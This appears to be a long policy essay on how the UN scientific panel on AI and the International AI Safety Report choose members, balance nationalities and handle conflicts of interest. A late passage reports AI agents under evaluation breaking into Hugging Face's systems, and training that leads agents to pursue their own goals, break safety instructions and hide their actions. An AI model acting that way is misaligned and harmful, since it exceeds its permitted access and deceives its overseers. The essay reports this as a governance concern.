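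Respondents strongly preferred broad participation, and in all six countries they preferred the UN to lead. Joint leadership by India and Brazil appealed to them less, which suggests that they wanted a body open to everyone more than one led by the South. These results are preliminary and come from a slide presentation that plots the effects without listing their sizes. How many countries join an agreement is also a separate question from how seats on its board are divided.

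A later experiment covered more of the global South. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. They preferred international to national regulation by only about three percentage points, and safety to innovation by 12.

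People in Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for an international body was therefore weakest in the two countries that develop most of the leading models. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs did not differ significantly from everyone else on this point. The study did not vary how seats or votes were allocated, so it measures support for an international body but not for any particular way of running one.

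American opinion seems to depend on the question asked. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 US adults, offered six possible overseers for powerful AI, including the US government and a private company. Respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, though they also thought American dominance in AI was very important.

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) found that Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. A Pew Research Center poll in 25 countries also found that people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI (reported in *AI anxiety*, Combs, 2025). People may therefore care more about having a compatriot on a panel than about its overall balance. The UN's AI panel can include people from only about a fifth of member countries.

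### How different errors cancel

In theory, mixed groups judge better because people with different backgrounds make different mistakes, which partly cancel when the group combines its estimates. This argument does not depend on whether anyone trusts the group. Suppose three experts estimate what share of a region's hospitals will use AI to read X-rays in two years, and the answer turns out to be 50%. If they estimated 30%, 40% and 65%, each was wrong by at least 10 percentage points, but their average of 45% was wrong by only 5.

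| Panel | Estimates (%) | Members' average error (points) | Group's average estimate (%) | Group's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar experts | 58, 60, 62 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Mixed experts | 35, 48, 70 | 12 | 51 | 1 |
| Mixed experts, one with little knowledge | 35, 48, 97 | 21 | 60 | 10 |
| Mixed experts who all trusted the same misleading report | 50, 63, 85 | 16 | 66 | 16 |

The mixed experts are individually a little worse than the similar ones, but much more accurate as a group. A group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, which measures how far they spread around the group's average. This gives 102.7 − 2.7 = 100 for the similar experts and 209.7 − 208.7 = 1 for the mixed experts.

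This formula holds for any set of numbers, so it cannot show that adding diversity helps. A new member with a wild guess increases both the variance and the average error. In the third row, one poor estimate removes the mixed panel's advantage. In the last row, members still disagree, but a shared source has pushed all their estimates upwards, and none falls below the true value to offset the others.

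Experts who talk to each other can lose some of this benefit. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of Switzerland's borders. When students could see each other's answers, their estimates converged without the group becoming more accurate. But Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested 1,360 people online and found that exchanging estimates improved accuracy when everyone had similar influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group's estimates were more likely to get worse.

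That matters for panels where a few well-known scientists do most of the talking. As a precaution, such panels can collect each member's estimate privately before discussion begins. However, the students and online volunteers answered questions with known answers, and experts who argue about evidence for a year may correct more of each other's mistakes.

Members also have to share what only they know. Psychologists test this by giving each member of a group some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts point to the wrong choice, so the group can find the right one only by pooling the rest. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making*, combined 65 such studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose information was split among members spent most of their discussion on facts everyone already knew. They were eight times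 less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The puzzles exaggerate the problem, because researchers design them so that the obvious answer is wrong. But the results still suggest one reason why a developing-country author can have a place on an IPCC chapter team but little effect on the text.

### Mixed teams at work

Research on working teams has found smaller benefits from diversity than the theory might suggest. *Unraveling the effects of cultural diversity in teams* (Stahl, Maznevski and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 108 studies of 10,632 teams. Culturally mixed teams were more creative but had more conflict and were less cohesive, and on average cultural diversity had close to zero relationship with performance. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) found that differences in expertise and training had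 a small positive relationship with performance, while differences in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity had no significant relationship with it. Most of this research is correlational, and companies do not assign people to teams at random.

Wikipedia is a closer parallel to a scientific assessment, because strangers have to agree on a text. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science, and found that articles edited by a balance of liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those edited mainly by one side. But these editors chose which articles to work on and could leave when they liked, whereas members of a UN panel are less free to leave a dispute and may be working under their governments' scrutiny.

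### The Hong and Page theorem

Supporters of diversity often cite a stronger claim, that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individuals. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) tested this with a computer model. Simulated problem-solvers searched for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random values. Each checked the numbers at three fixed distances ahead, such as 2, 5 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher one. When one got stuck, another continued from the same place. Ten randomly chosen solvers scored about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than the ten best, because the best solvers used similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

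Hong and Page also proved a theorem with a similar conclusion. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem's assumptions more or less guarantee the result. One assumption is that wherever a solver gets stuck, another in the pool can find an improvement. A large enough random group will include all the solvers it needs, so it always reaches the best answer. The pool is also so large that the group of "best" solvers is made up of copies of a single one. The theorem therefore compares a complete set of skills with one skill repeated many times, a choice that nobody selecting a panel faces.

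The computer model does not rely on copies, but its result depends on the kind of problem. Grim, Singer and colleagues reran it on less random landscapes, where neighbouring places had similar values, and groups of the best solvers often won (*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, 2019). On a random landscape, success in one place reveals little about what will work in the next, so being "best" means little, whereas real expertise usually carries over from one problem to another. The model's solvers also recognise a better answer as soon as they see it, while members of an AI panel may disagree about whether a new test measures anything useful.

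### Nationality and knowledge

Seat quotas select members by nationality, but the errors in a group's judgement cancel out because its members differ in what they know and how they reason. Two machine-learning researchers from Kenya and Canada who trained in the same laboratory may make the same mistakes, while a nurse and a chip designer who are both from Nairobi may share very little knowledge. The IPBES panel is balanced by region but consists almost entirely of natural scientists.

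Nationality is a better proxy when the missing knowledge is local. Someone who has worked in Ethiopian hospitals is more likely to know whether an AI system can handle patient notes that mix Amharic and English, and most such people are Ethiopian. But selectors can ask directly for the expertise they need, as the ozone treaty's technical panel does, instead of asking for an African member who may never have worked in a hospital.

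## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no seat quotas. Its rules call for geographical balance without specifying how much, and no more than two of the 40 members can share a nationality. Unlike a quota, this cap doesn't guarantee anyone a seat, and the selectors decide who fills the seats it frees.

### Resolution 79/325

Governments agreed to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly adopted the details by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), also sets up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the panel presents its report.

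Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. The criteria are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. The Secretary-General must also take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

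The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

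The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It produces one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter thematic briefs. The co-chairs discuss the panel's work with the Assembly up to twice a year, but unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the text. The UN does not review or approve the findings either, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

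The resolution has no rules on how members reach conclusions, who reviews their drafts or when someone with a conflict of interest must stand aside. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary settled such matters. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague text out of expediency. The panel's members, most of them new to the UN, therefore have to write their own procedures. If 30 members accepted a sentence and ten rejected it, the resolution would allow the panel to delete the sentence, print both views or take a vote.

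### The drafts of 2025

Governments disagreed most about their own role. By Oweke's account, developing countries wanted more say over who joined the panel and a loose link through which governments could guide its administration. Countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both positions had respectable reasons, but they also suited the countries that held them. Developing countries have a large majority in any UN plenary, while richer countries have more of the well-known AI researchers and could expect to do well if expertise were the only criterion.

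The first revised draft, of 15 May 2025, gave governments a large role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, describes a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. A committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's members. The plenary would have elected half the committee from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half.

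The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a milder arrangement that month. Experts would draft the annual report, and an advisory council could review it and add footnotes. The council could then have recorded an objection without removing the disputed sentence, which usually doesn't happen in the IPCC's approval process.

CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that both the plenary and the committee were dropped from the draft on 4 June. The Secretary-General would now recommend a closed list of 40 names to the Assembly. The first draft had also tied the panel's chairs and vice-chairs to the five UN regional groups, while the second instead paired a developed country with a developing one.

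The third revision of the draft resolution, on 24 June, added the nationality cap and the ban on UN employees (Digital Watch, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). The cap was later removed and then restored.

| | Second revision | Third revision | Fourth revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of two members | None | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality or affiliation |
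| Government nominees | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| UN employees | Not mentioned | Barred | Barred | Barred |

*Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the UN General Assembly's second revision, asked candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The third revision made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives, which made the scope of the duty less clear. Under the fourth revision, 40 Americans from 20 institutions would have satisfied the cap, though not the separate call for geographical balance. None of the drafts records which governments asked for these changes.

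Developing countries therefore lost the plenary but kept a mention of governments' nominees and gained a limit on how many seats the leading AI powers could hold.

Governments also wanted to limit the role of UN offices. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The resolution therefore asks for support from across the UN, but in practice that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the telecommunications agency ITU and from UNESCO. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies also helped with the first report, as did three people from the UN University, who answer to the panel on matters of content. Although UN employees cannot be members of the panel, the UN is evidently still involved in the drafting.

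### From 2,600 applicants to one list

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. That is about 65 applicants per place, compared with fewer than six nominees per place for the IPCC's seventh assessment.

Anyone could apply directly, whereas experts usually need a cooperative government official or a nominating organisation to join the environmental bodies. But the open call also shifted power to the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which reviewed the applications. The UN says that reviewers assessed expertise first and then considered discipline, geography, gender and level of development, but it has not said how much weight they gave each of these.

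A large applicant pool makes regional balance easier to achieve, because selectors are more likely to find a strong candidate from every region. But some regions may still have few applicants with a particular skill. For example, there could be 200 African applicants, of whom only two know how to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities.

On 4 February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed exactly 40 people for the panel. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists their countries. The Assembly could accept or reject the list but had no alternative candidates. The IPBES plenary has no alternatives either, but it receives five separate regional lists. A single selector can balance the disciplines across the whole panel, and governments know whom to hold responsible for the result.

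### The vote of February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, which often means only that a delegation was absent or had lost its vote over unpaid dues.

According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American representative objected, "with sovereignty in mind", to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about where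 a UN assessment might lead, since governments that share an official account of the risks may find it easier to agree on rules.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest. His official biography describes him as a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly voted on the whole list, and it could not oppose Neznamov without withholding support from the other 39 people.

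Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China, the bloc Oweke had represented. It recalled the bloc's demand for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance, and regretted the call for a vote. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Iran said developing countries must be heard.

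Many American allies welcomed the appointments. Cyprus spoke for the European Union and other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

The panel has wide support among governments, but not from the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve on it. Scientists who can apply on their own account can take part even when their government is opposed, as American authors have at the IPCC. US opposition may make it harder for the panel to get information or money from the country.

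### The 40 members

Counting the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* by nationality gives the following distribution.

| UN regional group | Members | Share of panel | Share of UN members | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 57% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% | 4% |
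| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 38% | 15% | 12% |

The Western group has almost the same share of seats as it had among IPBES authors, for whom governments also reserved no regional places. Africa and Asia-Pacific have slightly larger shares than they had there, while Latin America and the Caribbean has a clearly smaller one. If seats were divided equally among the regional groups, each would have eight members. The Western group would lose seven seats and Asia-Pacific two, and those nine would go to Eastern Europe and to Latin America and the Caribbean.

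Under the UN climate convention's classification, a majority of the panel's members, 22, come from developing countries. Those 22 include members from Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and without them the number is 18. Four members come from countries on the UN's list of least developed countries: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda.

Counting members by workplace would give a different result again, because four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America (Luxembourg, ETH Zurich, Princeton and Dalhousie in Canada). Members who work abroad can keep ties to Africa. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a government that wants the panel to understand what it is like to run an AI laboratory on an African budget should consider where members work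 as well as their nationality.

About 27 members are mainly academics and seven work mainly for companies. Most of the rest are at public research bodies or non-profit organisations. About 30 are computer scientists or AI engineers. The others include two physicists, a physician, an economist, a philosopher, a journalist and a specialist in children's rights. This is a wider range than the IPBES panel has had, though one economist is few for a body that must judge how AI will affect jobs, prices and taxes.

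The panel has 19 women and 21 men. It reports that 88% of leading AI researchers are men, so the selectors must have either searched well beyond that group or chosen a much larger share of its women than of its men.

### What the two-person cap does

The cap affects the United States and China most. The panel's first report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), attributes 59 notable AI models in 2025 to American institutions, 35 to Chinese institutions and 13 to the rest of the world. These figures are somewhat higher than Stanford HAI's. If seats were proportional to these models, the United States and China would hold about 88% of the seats.

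| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Seats in proportion to models | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| Members by nationality | 2 | 2 | 36 |

Two countries with 88% of the models have 10% of the seats. Germany, which also has two members, is level with both.

However, counting members by nationality understates the American presence. According to their biographies, 11 members work at universities in the United States or at American technology companies, but only two of them are American. The other nine include an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, a Latvian and a Senegalese at Princeton, an Italian who is chief scientist at Salesforce and an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. None of the 38 members from outside China mentions a Chinese employer. American institutions recruit from all over the world, so the same cap restricts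 China much more than the United States.

The limit on affiliations partly addresses this. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed, so the limit may have kept out a third applicant from either. Switzerland, one of the leading countries for AI researchers per head, has no national on the panel, but two members work there.

Critics argue that caps exclude talent. Frontier AI work is concentrated in a few places, and a large share of the people who understand it best are American or Chinese. If the panel needs a specialist in training large models, one in computer chips and one in testing for dangerous capabilities, and the best applicant for each is American, the Secretary-General has to leave one of them out and appoint someone who knows less. A climate panel can replace excluded experts more easily, since many countries have good climate scientists. The AI panel is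 also more likely to misjudge what the latest models can do if none of its members has built one.

Defenders can reply that the panel reviews published research, which a good computer scientist in Chile or Poland can read as well as one in California. With 2,600 applicants, the drop in quality from the third-best American to the best remaining candidate may be very small. The panel can also form working groups and consult any number of outside experts of any nationality. A panel with 22 Americans would have struggled to persuade developing countries that it was not an American project.

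The reply is convincing for most of the panel's work but less so for knowledge that companies don't publish. No member's biography mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, and only two members work at Google DeepMind or Meta. The nationality cap is probably not the reason, because these companies employ people from dozens of countries. Governments wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, and people with senior jobs there may lack the time or permission to serve. Abolishing the cap would add more American professors to the panel before it added people with the companies' unpublished knowledge.

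### A first report in three months

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Members had met in person for three days and online more than 60 times since March. The Dialogue's date set the deadline, and the panel postponed wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards.

The report covers seven areas: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Its main warning is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence may be too late to act.

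Some passages are the kind that supporters of broad membership hoped for. In one, the panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Systems have translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". In another, the panel explains that safeguards built around English may miss a scam that uses mobile money in an East African language. It is not public whether the African members supplied these examples, and a well-read panel of Europeans could have found the same studies. The panel also concedes that most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking countries. As with climate research on Africa, broader membership cannot make up for a lack of funded studies.

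The panel lists seven gaps in the evidence, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will raise output across whole economies and how much AI increases the risk of engineered pandemics.

The report is less open about disagreement among the panel's own members. It is supposed to record both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but it does not identify the points on which members differed. A notice at the front says that the text represents "a broad consensus", that no member has to endorse every point, and that members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". "Unilateral" is presumably a hasty mistake for "unanimous". The ozone treaty's technical panel, by contrast, must reflect minority views in its reports.

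The panel has only one economist, so readers may be missing some of the debate about AI's effect on jobs. The report contrasts a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies may also differ because they looked at different workers or used different methods, or because something other than AI caused the American decline. Two economists who disagreed about this could have explained the dispute in a paragraph.

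### How specialists received it

A week after the launch, a group at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the panel's methods, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They say the report smooths over disagreement, and they want the panel to explain how it chooses priorities, what counts as consensus and how strong the evidence is for each finding. One of the group, Virginia Dignum, supported the panel's creation and had served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

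They also object that the panel warns against letting AI companies test their own products and then relies heavily on evidence from those companies or people close to them. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, traces the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic pages and a blog post from Mozilla, which had taken part in Anthropic's programme. The criticism is fair, although when a company gives few outsiders access to a model, its own account may be most of the available evidence. The panel could still have labelled such claims as the developer's.

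The Umeå researchers think that the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. The report's contents only partly support this view. Of the eight findings the panel puts first, two are mainly about advanced capabilities and autonomous agents. The others deal with the concentration of the industry, languages, the AI divide between countries, the conditions for useful AI, information and human rights. The co-chairs' interests are easy to recognise in the list, but they differ, with Bengio interested in control of AI systems and Ressa in the integrity of information.

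Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that lawmakers who rely on this wording would overlook the people responsible. He is right about the definition, but the panel states elsewhere in its report that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, which a legislator who copied only the definition would miss.

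Another critic, in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, accepts the panel's warning about concentration but doubts its proposed remedies. The panel suggests that private investment and a global fund could help countries without their own AI industry. The critic points out that a data centre built by a domestic firm may still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

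The report includes much of what developing countries had said in February that they wanted. It has a section on countries' capacity to influence AI development, and it proposes joint doctoral programmes, regional safety institutes and access to computing power. It describes open models, which anyone can download and adapt, as both an opportunity for poorer countries and a security risk. In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) emphasised that members from all five regional groups had written the report together. This is a weak basis for judging legitimacy. Whether governments cite the findings when they write laws or negotiate will be a better one.

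The timetable had drawbacks, but a slower report would have had others. The panel wrote that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). A figure can therefore go out of date within five months. If the panel had followed the IPCC's schedule, its report would have described AI systems that nobody used any more.

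### Conflicts of interest

Four members work mainly for large American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Another works at Sberbank, and Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba's cloud business before moving to a research laboratory. Like the industry experts on the ozone treaty's technical panel, these members have useful knowledge and work, or have worked, for companies with a stake in the findings.

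Readers of the panel's preliminary report cannot tell who drafted the page with its short history of open-source AI, which names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat. They also cannot tell whether members with links to those four companies took part, or whether anyone asked them not to. Any such history would mention most of these models, though, and the panel warns on the same page that open models are hard to control once released.

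Academics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. The report relies on a 2026 paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a panel member, for its estimate that more than 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems. Scientific assessments routinely cite work by their own authors, because selectors look for people who have done important research. The usual protection is to have someone who didn't write the paper judge it.

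Tucker and colleagues compared how other bodies handle disclosure. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The Umeå group recommends that the AI panel publish its forms, set up a committee and adopt rules on when members must withdraw. The ozone treaty's technical panel, which already has publication and withdrawal rules, has kept its industry experts.

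The resolution provides no new funds and encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence, and proposed a common pool so that no donor's money could be matched to a particular piece of work. Independent critics are hard to find in this field, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

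The dispute sharpened on 21 September, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York. The brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

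Four days later the British news site Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) identifies those companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

A finding can be right despite a conflict of interest, and here it is hard to say which way any bias would run. The brief was damaging to OpenAI, which a donor with money in the company would not be expected to want. But Salvaggio argues that warnings about the terrifying power of AI work as free advertising for the firms that sell it. Donors who finance both AI companies and research on AI risk may also sincerely believe that the risks are large, and support scientists who agree. Outsiders cannot test any of these possibilities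 without knowing who paid for what and who wrote which passages.

The episode also exposed a gap in the rules on representation. In 2025, negotiators spent months working out how to protect the panel from governments, and they limited how many members could come from any one country or institution. Their affiliation rules do not cover donors, so members from different universities and continents can depend on the same foundation, without any limit on their number.

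The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, and can then decide whether to keep the panel's terms of reference. The panel's current members serve until February 2029.

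## The International AI Safety Report

Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report than over the UN panel. They wrote the panel's terms of reference and appointed its members, though they do not approve its findings. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, chooses the writers and settles disputed wording. About 30 governments nominate experts who advise him but have no veto.

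The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. They cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems, such as chatbots, that can do many different tasks.

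### The chair's powers

The UK government said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its guiding principles. However, the report's arrangements for controlling the text are almost the opposite of the IPCC's. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the rules for the first report, gives the chair the final decision on that report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. The chair also appoints a group of senior advisers. The rules call for experts with a breadth of views and, "where relevant", a diversity of backgrounds, but set no regional target for writers.

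The governments' nominees sit on an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and nominees who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government can hold up a sentence in an IPCC summary until it is changed, but a nominee to this panel cannot block text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later suggested much the same arrangement for the UN panel.

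Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used this right in the interim report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Its section on differing views contains his objections to the report's negative tone and to missing material on society and rights. Neither full edition lists such a section in its table of contents, although nominees could still have dissented in footnotes. The 2025 edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, has a general statement that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The rules give writers no right to print a dissent, so a writer who loses an argument must accept the text or leave.

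The UK has more influence over the report than any other government. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat helps recruit the writers, collects the nominees' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five worked at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Bengio wrote that the UK had agreed to the writers' complete independence, but British officials could still follow the drafting much more closely than officials from Brazil or Japan.

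### Who writes and who reviews

Each edition lists its contributors with their institutions. The table lists writers and senior advisers under the country where their institution is headquartered, and nominees under the country that nominated them. "Writers" includes the lead writers but not Bengio. Developing countries are those classified as such under the UN climate convention.

| | Writers, 2025 | Writers, 2026 | Senior advisers, 2025 | Senior advisers, 2026 | Nominees, 2025 | Nominees, 2026 |
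|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Other developed countries | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other developing countries | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| International, independent or unclear | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 33 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 32 |

A few classifications are debatable. Some small research groups work mostly online, and two advisers in 2025 are listed only with jobs they took up later, at Meta and at the Nigerian company EqualyzAI. Reclassifying these people would change a cell's count by one or two.

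Developing countries supplied 15 of the 30 national nominees in 2025 but two of the 30 writers. In 2026 they supplied 15 of the 29 national nominees and one of the 33 writers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. No writer of either edition worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. No nominee from any country is on either list of writers, so the nominees from developing countries reviewed the text but did not write it.

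Counting contributors by the country of their institution understates the range of nationalities, as it does at the IPCC. Hoda Heidari, a writer in 2025, works at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, but the UN panel lists her under Iran. The reports do not publish contributors' nationalities, so readers cannot use them to count contributors by nationality.

The group of outside reviewers became somewhat broader in 2026. New reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies, Digital Futures Lab in India, and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company. Leading AI developers also reviewed drafts, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, for the first time, OpenAI. None of the writers listed a job at any of these developers. The report can therefore draw on some of the companies' knowledge without their staff drafting its findings, though a company may still choose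 what to reveal in its comments.

Bengio seems to have tried harder to include a range of opinions than a range of countries. Sayash Kapoor, a writer of both editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to both, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also advisers to both, think AI could escape human control. Including both views helps guard against a one-sided text, but it does less to bring in knowledge of how AI systems work in a Nigerian bank or an Indonesian clinic.

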